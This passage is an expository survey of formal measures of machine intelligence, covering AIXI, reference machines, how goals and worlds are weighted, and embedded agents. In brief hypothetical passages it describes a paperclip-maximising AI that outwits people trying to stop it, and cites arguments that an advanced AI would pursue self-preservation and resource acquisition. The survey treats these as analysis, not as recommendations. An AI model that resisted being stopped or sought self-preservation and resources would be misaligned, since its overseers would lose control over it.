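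A limit on these lengths would exclude the first machine if m is large, since for a thousand rounds it needs up to a thousand bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because it is hardly contrived by this test. With ε at 0.01, it needs only 7 bits to imitate the ordinary machine, and a simple policy such as doing nothing adds little to the length in the other direction.

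Making AIXI follow a terrible policy takes more bits. AIXI follows a policy only while it expects the policy to earn more than ε, so one that earns almost nothing requires a very small ε. But even when ε is one millionth, the dogmatic machine needs only 20 bits. Any limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many machines that nobody objects to.

Another problem with such limits, according to Leike and Hutter, is that someone has to choose the trusted machine from which to measure, which raises the original question again.

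### The search for a natural machine

It is hard to single out one machine as the most natural. Legg and Hutter hoped that choosing a simple machine would keep the problem small, but which machine is simplest depends on what one counts, such as the states of a Turing machine, the parts of a circuit or the symbols in the definition of a language. Each kind of machine also has its own bias. For example, built-in operations on lists shorten the programs for worlds made of lists, and built-in rules of logic do the same for worlds that follow those rules.

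Müller tried to find a way of weighting universal machines that doesn't rely on taste. Since unnatural machines seem hard to imitate, a machine fed random bits should seldom end up imitating one. Müller considered a random walk through the universal machines, in which each random bit either leaves the current machine as it is or turns it into another. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over all the machines.

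The walk doesn't settle into a fixed distribution over machines. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which each machine turns into the next, a slightly altered copy of itself, with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever. The walk does settle on some smaller collections of machines, but someone has to choose the collection.

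Müller also argues that every similar attempt must fail. For example, a description of the state of a gas could list the particles' positions before their speeds, or after them. Each format is a relabelling of the other, and a relabelled machine is as universal as the original. A rule that treated all relabellings alike would have to give infinitely many descriptions the same probability, which is impossible unless that probability is zero.

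This is a strong argument against finding the right machine by mathematics alone. It doesn't show that all machines are equally good for measuring intelligence, because a tester may have other reasons to care about some worlds more than others.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not found a natural machine either, but it has made the alternatives clearer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write in their preferred languages, with the translation programs counted openly as part of their background information. This agreement would make intelligence scores comparable between laboratories, even if the chosen machine were a bad one.

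Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of a machine, because someone must still choose how much each machine counts. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted average over all universal machines always matches the weighting of some single universal machine. Young also shows that data can partly replace this choice. As the average adapts to a growing collection of examples from one source, its average error per example, compared with the true source, shrinks to zero. This helps a predictor that has examples to learn from, but for an intelligence test, someone would first have to decide which collection of worlds to use as the examples.

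Another response is to trust only conclusions that hold on every machine. Under one theory discussed in *Realism about the external world* (2026), only these conclusions count as predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, so it proves its main theorem on universal weightings for all machines.

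This works for theorems but leaves no way to rank agents by intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable world and better in some. So if two agents earn different amounts in some world, each must do better than the other in at least one world. Hibbard's construction can put half the weight on either of those worlds, so no agent ranks above another on every machine.

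### Do simple worlds count too much?

Some critics object to the weights even when the machine is sensible. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* argues that worlds with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all worlds are more complex than that.

The figure of 100 bits is stated too confidently. Each extra bit of complexity halves a world's weight but roughly doubles the number of worlds, so worlds above 100 bits can hold a noticeable share of the total weight. This weakens the objection less than it seems to, because many complex worlds consist of a short rule and a long list of arbitrary details, such as a fixed record of coin tosses. To an agent that doesn't know the record, such a world is much like a simple one where the coins are tossed afresh.

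Hibbard similarly objects that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the programs in an intelligence test are the questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so they should arguably count for more. He also notes that a few lucky early moves in a simple world may add more to a score than skilful play in a very difficult one.

Hibbard himself partly answers this objection. There are infinitely many worlds but only a finite number at each level of complexity, so weights with a finite total must approach zero as complexity grows. On any machine, a finite set of worlds determines all but a tiny part of the score. The objection therefore applies to every weighted sum over all computable worlds, not just Legg and Hutter's.

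A simple world can still be hard. A few lines of code can multiply two large random primes, show the agent the product and reward it for finding the factors, and the tester can make this task as hard as they like. Scoring well on a measure that depends mostly on simple worlds may therefore still require a lot of ability. How much it requires depends on which worlds are simple, which in turn depends on the choice of machine.

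### Equal weights

One way to keep simple worlds from dominating is to limit the number of worlds and weight them equally. Hibbard works out the consequences of this approach. He cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^90 bits, so a finite model need not be trivial.

Each world in his model is a table. For every state the world can be in and every action the agent can take, the table gives the next state, an observation and a reward. The number of states must lie between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit prevents a few tiny worlds from dominating. The upper limit makes the number of worlds finite, so larger worlds can have as much weight as smaller ones, or more. Worlds of the same size count equally.

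Hibbard then proves that if no world ever returns to an earlier state, all agents get the same score. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1, and take one entry in the table, such as the one for state 7 and the action "up". Every world where this entry gives a reward of 0 has a counterpart that differs only in giving 1 there. An agent can reach the entry only once, and its experience in the two worlds is the same until then, so it is equally likely to reach the entry in either world. When it does, its average reward is 0.5. The same holds for all the other entries, so every agent scores 0.5, whether it plans carefully or acts at random.

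Hibbard argues that the real universe meets the condition that states never repeat because, by the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always happening somewhere.

The agents tie because in this collection of worlds the past contains no information about the future, so learning doesn't help. A useful measure must therefore give extra weight to worlds where the past helps predict the future. This gives some support to Legg and Hutter's appeal to simplicity, since short programs tend to produce regular behaviour. But it also supports any other weighting that favours regular worlds, and there are many such weightings.

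### Weights taken from the real world

Hibbard's solution is to write the worlds in an ordinary programming language. The programs have fixed memory and cannot call themselves, which keeps every world finite. Their length must be between a minimum and a maximum. Actions and observations are numbers. Short programs that mix arithmetic with "if" statements usually respond smoothly to small changes in the agent's actions, with occasional jumps. An agent can therefore learn from situations similar but not identical to the present one, as people do.

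He accepts that this skews the measure towards worlds like ours. In his view, the definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people formed by using their minds in the physical world.

An ordinary programming language is still a reference machine, and someone could add a one-word command that plays chess. The test's main safeguard is that people designed such languages for other purposes. This is sensible in practice, but two ordinary languages, or two choices of the length limits, may still rank close competitors differently.

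The weights could also depend on how long a world's program runs. A common formula adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so a 50-bit program that runs for a million steps counts as about 70 bits. This makes the weights computable in principle, because a tester can stop a program once it exceeds its allowed running time. The formula assumes that slow worlds matter less, and it does not protect against Hibbard's machine if the chosen world runs quickly.

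Another approach is based on usefulness. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) recounts that Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter took a first reference machine and studied how to build better ones, on which programs of high utility are short. To apply this approach to an intelligence measure, a tester would need to know which worlds are worth doing well in before measuring anyone's ability to do well. The result would also depend on the first machine.

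Each world could instead be weighted by how often living things have had to cope with something like it during their evolution. Worlds full of rivals, prey and partners would then count heavily even though their programs are long. This weighting would suit a comparison between animals, but using it to judge a machine assumes that the problems organisms faced are the right test for something that may never need to find food or avoid a predator.

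The most direct option is to build space, objects and elementary physics into the reference machine, so that realistic worlds have short programs. Test results would then be a better guide to how an agent would do in practice, but a worse measure of how well it learns. An agent with built-in knowledge of our physics would get a head start, while one that could quickly master an unfamiliar physics would get little credit for it. The weights would also depend on what people currently believe about the real world, so a new discovery could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

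## Choosing which goals count

Legg and Hutter weight worlds by simplicity, and because each world includes its own reward rule, they weight goals by simplicity too. A goal that takes 20 more bits to describe than another in the same surroundings counts for about a millionth as much. "Keep the lamp lit" will outweigh "bring up a healthy child" by far more than a factor of a million. An evaluator who disagrees with these weights can only change the reference machine, which also changes the weights of the surroundings.

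### What a reward signal leaves out

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ignores the reward signal, might build factories and outwit everyone who tries to stop it, yet collect very little reward. Legg and Hutter's measure would rank it low, although few people would call it stupid.

Letting each agent supply its own reward doesn't help much. *On the universal definition of intelligence* considers an agent that rewards itself for minimising surprise. Such a reward can explain behaviour after the fact, but it can't be tested, so an evaluator has nothing to measure directly.

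Some goals may not be expressible as a reward at all. The "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) discusses examples where this fails if the reward depends only on the current situation. For instance, an agent that should visit every room of a house exactly once needs a reward that takes account of where it has already been. Legg and Hutter's worlds allow such a reward, because rewards in them may depend on the whole history.

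Another problem also affects their measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a reward can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences meet several conditions. One is completeness, which requires a person to judge, for every pair of outcomes, that one is better or that they are equally good. Someone who wants to save both a dying language and a rare beetle may have made no such judgment about the two. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, so it imposes a comparison that the person hasn't made.

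### Separate weights for worlds and goals

Goertzel takes the payout rule out of the world and gives it a weight of its own. The resulting measure, pragmatic general intelligence, is meant for humans and practical AI systems, which are general to a degree but also specialise in certain goals and surroundings. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* gives the formula:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over worlds μ, goals g and time intervals T

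- ν(μ) is the weight of the world.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that world. Winning at chess can count for a lot in a world with a chessboard and for nothing in a world without one.
- τ(g, μ, T) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 if it doesn't.
- V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward the agent can expect during the interval, where the goal determines the rewards.

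Goertzel's agent receives the goal as an input, along with its observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter avoided this because they didn't want to assume that the agent understands language. But giving the agent its goal lets the evaluator test one agent on many goals in the same world.

The specialist S and the generalist G show what the extra weight can do. Suppose world 1 is a board game, and the values of 0.9 and 0.5 are for winning. The evaluator now adds a second goal in the same world, which is to make the game last as long as possible. S, which can only play to win, gets 0.1 for this, and G gets 0.6. The worlds keep their weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each goal has one natural time interval, so τ is 1 throughout. (The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would change both scores by the same factor.)

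| World and goal | ν | γ | Contribution to S's score | Contribution to G's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, win | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2025 | 0.1125 |
| World 1, prolong the game | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.015 |
| World 2, original goal | 1/8 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| World 3, original goal | 1/16 | 1 | about 0.006 | about 0.038 |
| Total | | | about 0.236 | 0.240 |

With all of world 1's weight on winning, S leads G by 0.256 to 0.238. G takes the lead if more than one twelfth of that weight moves to the second goal.

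The evaluator still chooses the goals, and has more freedom than before. The advantage is that the choice is visible. Legg and Hutter's measure also contains a γ, roughly 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits needed to describe the goal once the world is known, but evaluators don't have to write it down or defend it.

Goertzel doubts that one reward can represent everything a real intelligence pursues. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* also considers agents with several goals, which need not be expected rewards. It looks for agents that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another. This avoids having to decide how much each goal matters relative to the others, but it usually leaves many agents unranked.

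### Equal weights for all goals

An evaluator could try to be neutral by counting every goal equally. Bennett (2023) does this in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment makes "a value judgement about goals".

Equal weights cause the same problem for goals as for Hibbard's worlds. Take one world, and let a goal be any rule that assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to every possible history. If all these rules count equally, every agent can expect half the maximum reward unless it receives the goal as an input. An agent that receives the goal, has two actions and knows what each leads to can expect 0.75 per round, because at least one action will earn the reward three times out of four. Equal weights are therefore useful only in a set-up like Goertzel's, where the agent is given the goal.

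A measure of general intelligence needs a list of goals, and the length of that list depends on the language used to describe them. In Bennett's framework, a task is a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct, and a finite vocabulary determines which inputs and outputs are possible. A vocabulary with fifty words for temperature and two for colour produces far more tasks about temperature, so temperature counts for more than colour even when every task has equal weight. Bennett ties the vocabulary to the physical system that does the thinking, so it isn't arbitrary for any one system. But to compare two systems with different bodies, an evaluator has to pick a vocabulary that covers both.

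### Rewards and punishments

A much weaker kind of neutrality requires only that each goal count as much as its opposite. Alexander and Hutter (2021) work out its consequences in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that a world can punish as well as reward. The total reward is then undefined in some worlds, such as one that alternates between 1 and −1 forever. They therefore admit only computable worlds where every agent's expected total exists and lies between −1 and 1.

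Every agent then has a twin, which acts as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Every world also has a reversed version, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. The twin's total reward in a world is the negative of the agent's total reward in the reversed world.

For the two agents to get opposite scores, the reference machine must give each world the same complexity as its reversed version. Legg and Hutter's formula then gives:

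Υ(twin of π) = −Υ(π)

The proof pairs each world with its reverse. The twin's total in a world is the negative of the agent's total in the reverse world, and both totals have the same weight, so the twin's weighted sum over all worlds is the negative of the agent's.

Any universal machine can be adapted to meet the condition by starting each program with an extra bit, which Alexander and Hutter write as POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After NEG, it does the same but flips the sign of every reward, both in the history it reads and in the result it returns. The machine must be able to detect where the program stops and the history begins, so they also require histories to be encoded so that no code is the ending of another.

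A three-round game shows the effect. In the left world, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.2 and pressing the right button gives −0.2. The right world reverses these rewards. A learner presses left first, then repeats its last press if the reward was positive and switches buttons if it was negative.

| Agent | Total in left world | Total in right world | Score if both weights are 1/8 | Score if the weights are 1/8 and 1/16 |
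|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0875 |
| Learner's twin | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.0625 |
| Always presses left | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.0375 |

With equal weights, the agent that always presses left scores 0, so it gets no credit for luck. Alexander and Hutter prove that every agent that ignores rewards also scores 0, because such an agent is its own twin and its score must therefore equal its own negative. This result is attractive for an agent that repeats one action, but less so for Deep Blue, which also scores 0 because it plays to win whether or not anyone rewards it.

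The twin's score of −0.1 may not mean that it is stupid, because it learns just as fast as the learner but puts what it learns to the opposite use. Leike makes the same point about Legg and Hutter's original scale, where the lowest score belongs to "AIXI's twin sister", an agent that minimises expected reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting them all right. They suggest that one could ignore the minus sign and use only the size of the score. They consider the signed score and its size "equally valid measures", the first of performance and the second of the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

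Taking the absolute value of the score lets the agent choose between two goals, getting more reward or getting less. The evaluator's weights still determine everything else. The change doesn't help the paperclip machine, which still scores 0 if it ignores rewards.

### Looking for a goal that fits the agent

Goal-directed intelligence starts from the agent's behaviour and looks for a goal that makes sense of it. It would be too easy to ask only whether some goal and some beliefs make the behaviour optimal. One can always invent a goal of doing exactly what the agent does, or beliefs on which doing anything else leads to disaster. The measure therefore charges for both. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies:

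K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

- U is the candidate goal, a rule that gives every possible history a number.
- ζ is the prior, the candidate beliefs about how the world will respond before the agent has seen anything. "Doing at least as well" means having an expected U at least as high as π's, according to these beliefs.
- K(π′) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the rival policy. The inequality has to hold for the simplest rival, so nobody can raise an agent's score by padding its program.
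- K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal.
- D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares ζ with ζ₀, the Solomonoff prior that AIXI starts from, and it is zero if the two are the same.
- g is what remains, the complexity that good performance requires beyond the complexity of the goal and the beliefs.

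Suppose a goal U takes 200 bits to describe, the beliefs take 50 bits, and no program shorter than 5,000 bits does as well as the agent. Then g is at least 4,750. An agent that follows a random list of 5,000 left and right moves also needs a program of about 5,000 bits. But a goal that favours exactly those moves must contain the list, so K(U) is also about 5,000 and g is about zero.

However, the penalty for beliefs can miss a prior designed to inflate an agent's score. D depends on how much probability ζ leaves for the Solomonoff prior. If ζ leaves it 1%, the penalty is at most 7 bits, whatever fills the other 99%. That 99% could go to a world that rewards the agent only as long as it follows the random list, as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Any policy that does as well must then contain the list, and the agent that blindly follows it gets a g of nearly 5,000. To prevent this, the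 measure would also have to penalize the length of the prior's description.

Program length alone misses some kinds of skill as well. With unlimited time, a short program can play perfect chess by trying every line of play, so superb chess needs few bits beyond the rules. A variant of the measure adds the logarithm of running time and a separate term for memory to program length, so an agent gets credit for finding good moves quickly. The evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give each of these resources.

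Changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a fixed number of bits, but it can multiply the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula by an enormous factor. Two agents with close scores may still swap ranks. Whether g is infinite, meaning that no computable policy does as well, doesn't depend on the machine.

This proposal goes the furthest so far towards removing the evaluator's choice of goals. A paperclip maker can score as high as a doctor, but the evaluator still chooses how to measure the complexity of goals, beliefs and policies. The drawback is that the measure no longer rewards breadth directly, because one sufficiently demanding goal is enough for a high score.

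### Rewards that come from the world itself

In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) asks whether a reward could come from the world itself, with no outside judge. The proposed reward, intervention complexity, has five properties. Taken at face value, their names mean that the reward comes from the world (environment-derivedness), exists in every world (universality), builds in nothing unnecessary (minimality), responds to differences between outcomes (sensitivity) and favours achieving something over achieving nothing (achievement preference).

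The reward depends on a resource function, ρ, such as program length, running time or energy. A simple version of the idea would set the complexity of an outcome x at the cost of the cheapest way to bring it about:

C(x) = the smallest ρ(p) among all policies p that bring about x

Which of two outcomes is harder can depend on which resource we count. Walking 1,000 steps down a straight corridor takes 1,000 actions, while opening a lock with a 100-digit code takes 100, so the lock is easier if we count actions. But it is harder if we count program length, because the program for the lock must contain the code, which takes about 332 bits, while the program for the walk only has to repeat one step until the corridor ends.

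McCane therefore arrives at a family of rewards, one for each resource function. The choice of function also determines whether the result can be computed. Counting actions is feasible, since the computing time grows only as a polynomial, but the version based on program length is uncomputable without an oracle, an outside source of answers. McCane then describes an agent by two numbers: its competence relative to the best that an oracle would allow, and how fast that competence improves with experience.

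Whoever selects ρ in effect decides whether the lock or the corridor is the greater achievement, and McCane describes ρ as encoding a bias. McCane presents the framework as needing no outside judgement of what is good, but that is true only of individual outcomes, which nobody has to rank directly. Choosing among a few familiar resources is at least a smaller decision than choosing among infinitely many goals.

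### Goals that help with most other goals

A maker of paperclips and a maker of staples want different things, but both need steel, energy and time. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources as goals that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably adopt almost regardless of what it ultimately wants. One could call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these convergent instrumental goals. The paperclip maker would then no longer score lower for failing to produce staples.

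The idea has no standard formula, but a simple one would be:

I(π) = Σ w(h) × A(π, h), where w(h) = Σ γ(g) × B(h, g)

Here h is an instrumental goal, A(π, h) is how well the agent achieves it, and B(h, g) is how much achieving it helps with a final goal g. The first sum runs over instrumental goals and the second over final goals. The formula again uses Goertzel's γ, in a simplified form, because "useful for most goals" is undefined until each final goal has a weight. Suppose a large supply of energy helps by 0.5 with three final goals and not at all with a fourth, which is to leave a valley untouched. If the four goals count equally, energy gets a weight of 0.375. If the valley goal counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, energy's weight falls to 0.15.

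The choice probably matters less here than in Goertzel's measure. Energy and survival would be useful under many different distributions over final goals, so the ranking should change less from one evaluator to the next. The ranking would also depend on the physics of the world, since that determines what is useful.

A more serious problem is that the measure counts what an agent tends to do, which depends on what it wants. A brilliant mathematician who lives quietly and owns nothing would score below a mediocre tycoon. Very impatient agents would score badly because they don't stop to gather resources, and an agent whose goal is to shut itself down as soon as possible would score almost nothing, however cleverly it pursued that goal. The measure is also of little use for single-step tasks, such as answering a mathematical question, where accumulating resources doesn't help.

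### Can goals and intelligence come apart?

All these measures assume that an agent's intelligence can be described separately from its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a strong form of this assumption. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the thesis as "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", but questions whether intelligence and goals can be separated, citing evidence that human thinking depends on having a body. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation highly unrealistic.

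Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that Legg and Hutter implicitly endorse the thesis, and rejects it. On this view the purpose of a system is what it does, and its body already implies a set of goals. (Bennett has a related complaint about the hardware that interprets a program.) Body, environment and goals together make up a task, and system A is more adaptable than system B if:

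tasks that B completes ⊂ tasks that A completes

This needs no weights, but an evaluator still has to choose when a task counts as complete. If the threshold is 0.5, G completes all three of the original tasks and S completes only the first, so G ranks higher. If it is 0.7, S completes the first task and G completes none, so S ranks higher. At 0.6, S completes the first task and G completes the other two, so neither ranks above the other. Bennett's 2023 paper treats different degrees of completion as different tasks. If all of them count, S and G are not comparable, and neither are most pairs of agents that are good at different things.

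Those who separate goals from intelligence can reply that a measure doesn't need the whole orthogonality thesis, on which every mind could have every goal. It only has to assume that an evaluator can give the same agent several goals and observe how well it does. Goertzel's agents allow this because the goal is an input, and the rest of the agent stays the same when the goal changes. Bennett's comparison also relies on a system remaining the same from one task to the next.

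*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes between strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper describes situations where an AI would have reason to change its own goal, which count against the strong version but not the weak one.

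The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make another argument against separation, roughly that a truly general intelligence would think about its goals and abandon silly ones. Häggström accepts in reply that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, but it might have no reason to, or it might reflect and keep them. If it did revise them, we would learn little about its intelligence by scoring it on goals it no longer has.

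The reply that treats goals as inputs works best for agents that take instructions and is weaker for a mouse. A trainer can change what the mouse has to do for its food but cannot make it want a longer board game. The mouse would score zero on many such goals, but those zeros don't measure how well it thinks.

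## Deciding where the agent ends and the world begins

Nearly every measure described so far treats the agent and the world as separate machines that exchange messages. In the usual formal version, Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, one Turing machine computes the agent, another computes the world, and only sensory information and motor outputs pass between them. Real agents, however, are part of the world. The atoms in a person's brain obey the same laws as the atoms in a chair, and a knock on the head can change how the person thinks.

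### An agent outside the world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind.

A conventional world can imitate some real dangers. If an anvil falls on a robot, for example, the world can stop responding to the robot's actions and give no more reward. But an agent's value depends only on its policy, so two programs that would always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one of them overheats its processor or takes a year over each move.

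Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI, the agent with the highest score, would compute forever and never act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI also doesn't consider a world with a second AIXI in it possible. It considers only worlds that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that.

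The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent joint AIXI, and they study it in a very simple world, where each observation copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the copying rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one, so the repair may still work in practice. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn the copying rule and every other deterministic world that a program can compute.

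Wyeth and Hutter think highly of another repair, which gives AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines, including machines that use the device. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain agents like it. This repair still assumes that the agent has unlimited time to think.

### From an unbounded agent to one that the world computes

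Orseau and Ring remove the separation in stages. They start from Legg's version of universal intelligence, written one step at a time:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | h) × ξ(o | h, a) × [r + V(π, h⁺)], summed over actions a and observations o

Here h is the history so far, and h⁺ is the history one step later. π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a, ξ(o | h, a) is the probability of observation o when simpler worlds get more weight, and r is the reward. The agent's score is its value before anything has happened.

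Next, they bring in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which considers only the policies that a given computer M can carry out:

best agent = the π in Π(M) with the highest Σ p(q) × u(π, q), summed over worlds q

Π(M) is the set of those policies, p(q) is the weight of world q, and u(π, q) is the utility of what happens when π acts in q. The program runs for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second, between observations. If it has not chosen an action by then, the computer sends a default one.

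Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas and let the program rewrite itself:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a, π⁺ | o) × ρ(o⁺ | h, a) × [γ u(h⁺) + V(π⁺, h⁺)], summed over a, π⁺ and o⁺

After the latest observation o, the program outputs an action and its successor, π⁺, within fixed limits on time and memory. The successor may be the same program with o written into it. The new observation is o⁺, and ρ is a model of the world that includes whatever the evaluator knows about it. A utility function u replaces the reward, and γ is the weight of the current step.

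So far the world can't touch the program. In the "space-embedded" version it can:

V(π, h) = Σ π(π′) × ρ(π⁺ | h, π′) × [γ u(h⁺) + V(π⁺, h⁺)], summed over π′ and π⁺

The program now only proposes a successor, π′. The actual successor, π⁺, may differ if someone installs an upgrade or a fault flips a bit. Actions and observations no longer need separate symbols, since both are bits in memory that the agent and the world share.

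A world with access to an agent's code can also discriminate against that particular agent, whereas a conventional world can distinguish agents only by their actions. For every agent, Orseau and Ring describe a world that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

In the space-embedded version, a separate machine still runs the program, instantly and without limits. The "space-time-embedded" version drops this machine:

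V(h) = Σ ρ(π⁺ | h) × [γ u(h⁺) + V(h⁺)], summed over π⁺

The history h is now the sequence of the agent's successive states. The formula has no separate term for the agent's choice, because the agent's thinking happens within the world. It needs no time limit either, since the world determines how much computing the agent gets. The most intelligent agent is the starting program of at most l bits with the highest value, where l is the most code the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can grow beyond l bits.

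Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and a particular pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so a good starting square might need to detect and avoid them.

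If gliders are rare, though, a stable heart in an empty square may score as well as anything cleverer, and the measure would then give a high score for durability. The measure also uses only one utility function, so an evaluator who wanted to measure breadth would have to add up scores across many utility functions.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring admit that they lack insight into ρ, which in the real-world case is the universe. They also point out that the line between agent and world may blur or vanish soon after the start. Later, the "agent" may be only the part of the world that the utility function depends on.

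### When one can still draw a line

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) shows when an agent inside a world fits the standard picture of a policy that exchanges actions and observations with an outside world. It also uses the Game of Life as an example, where what happens to a group of cells over the next few steps depends on the group and the cells around it. If, for some number of steps, those surrounding cells are exactly the agent's inputs, the standard picture holds. It fails if a glider can reach the agent's memory without passing through its inputs.

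This gives evaluators a way to check a proposed boundary, but several boundaries may pass.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure for embedded agents, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past. Suppose an agent's next actions and observations take 10,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 2,000 bits given its past. Its interactivity is the difference, 8,000 bits. Random behaviour scores about zero because the past doesn't help describe it. Endless repetition also scores low because its description is short even without the past.

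Lewandowski and colleagues use the world itself as the reference machine, so nobody has to choose one separately, but agents in different worlds then have different reference machines. Their measure, interactivity, also doesn't take success into account. In their experiment, each agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximise an approximation of interactivity. Linear neural networks sustained interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, while nonlinear networks, which can represent far more, collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that high interactivity indicates a capacity to learn other behaviour, including behaviour that earns reward. The experiment doesn't test this, because it contains no outside goals.

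### Choosing a program as a decision

In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy lists several problems with Legg and Hutter's measure. The efficiency problem is that the measure doesn't limit the agent's computing. The duality problem is that nothing can break the agent, because it is not part of the universe it models. Kosoy thinks the efficiency problem is easy to solve by scoring only programs for a machine that must output an action at every cycle. Kosoy finds Orseau and Ring's solution to the duality problem too general without constraints on ρ.

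*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) supplies a constraint. It starts from an innate model N, a rough description of the universe that includes the agent's hardware. N might describe how a computer works, for example, and leave its sensor readings open. Each hypothesis H about the universe then gets a weight:

w(H) = 2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

L(H) is the length of H in bits, t(H) is how long H stays compatible with N, and t is how long the evaluator expects N to hold. A hypothesis that is always compatible with N keeps its full simplicity weight. One that is compatible for exactly t keeps 63% of it, and one that is compatible for a tenth of t keeps less than 10%. The agent can therefore learn that N is wrong about its hardware, but it initially favors hypotheses that are compatible with N for longer.

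The evaluator also needs a utility function for scoring a history of the universe and a rule for identifying the agent's program in that history, for instance by reading the computer's memory at time 0. A program's intelligence is then the value of choosing it as the answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?", so the score depends on a decision theory.

- Evidential decision theory values a choice by what one would expect on learning that someone had made it.
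- Causal decision theory values a choice by what would happen if an outside intervention imposed it, leaving the past as it was.
- Updateless decision theory evaluates choices as outputs of the process that makes them, so a correct prediction of that process changes along with the choice. It doesn't treat the choice as evidence about which universe is real.

Two made-up cases show how a different program can become the most intelligent. In the first, rich and poor universes are equally likely. Program A earns 0.9 in rich universes and 0.1 in poor ones, and program B earns 0.05 more than A in both kinds of universe. But 80% of the universes where someone writes A are rich, and 80% of those where someone writes B are poor.

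The second case is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Kosoy also discusses. Before the robot exists, a perfect predictor puts 0.8 units of utility in box 1 if the robot will take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Box 2 always contains 0.1. For the causal score, suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that box 1 is full.

| Program | Evidential score | Causal score | Updateless score |
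|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Takes box 1 only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

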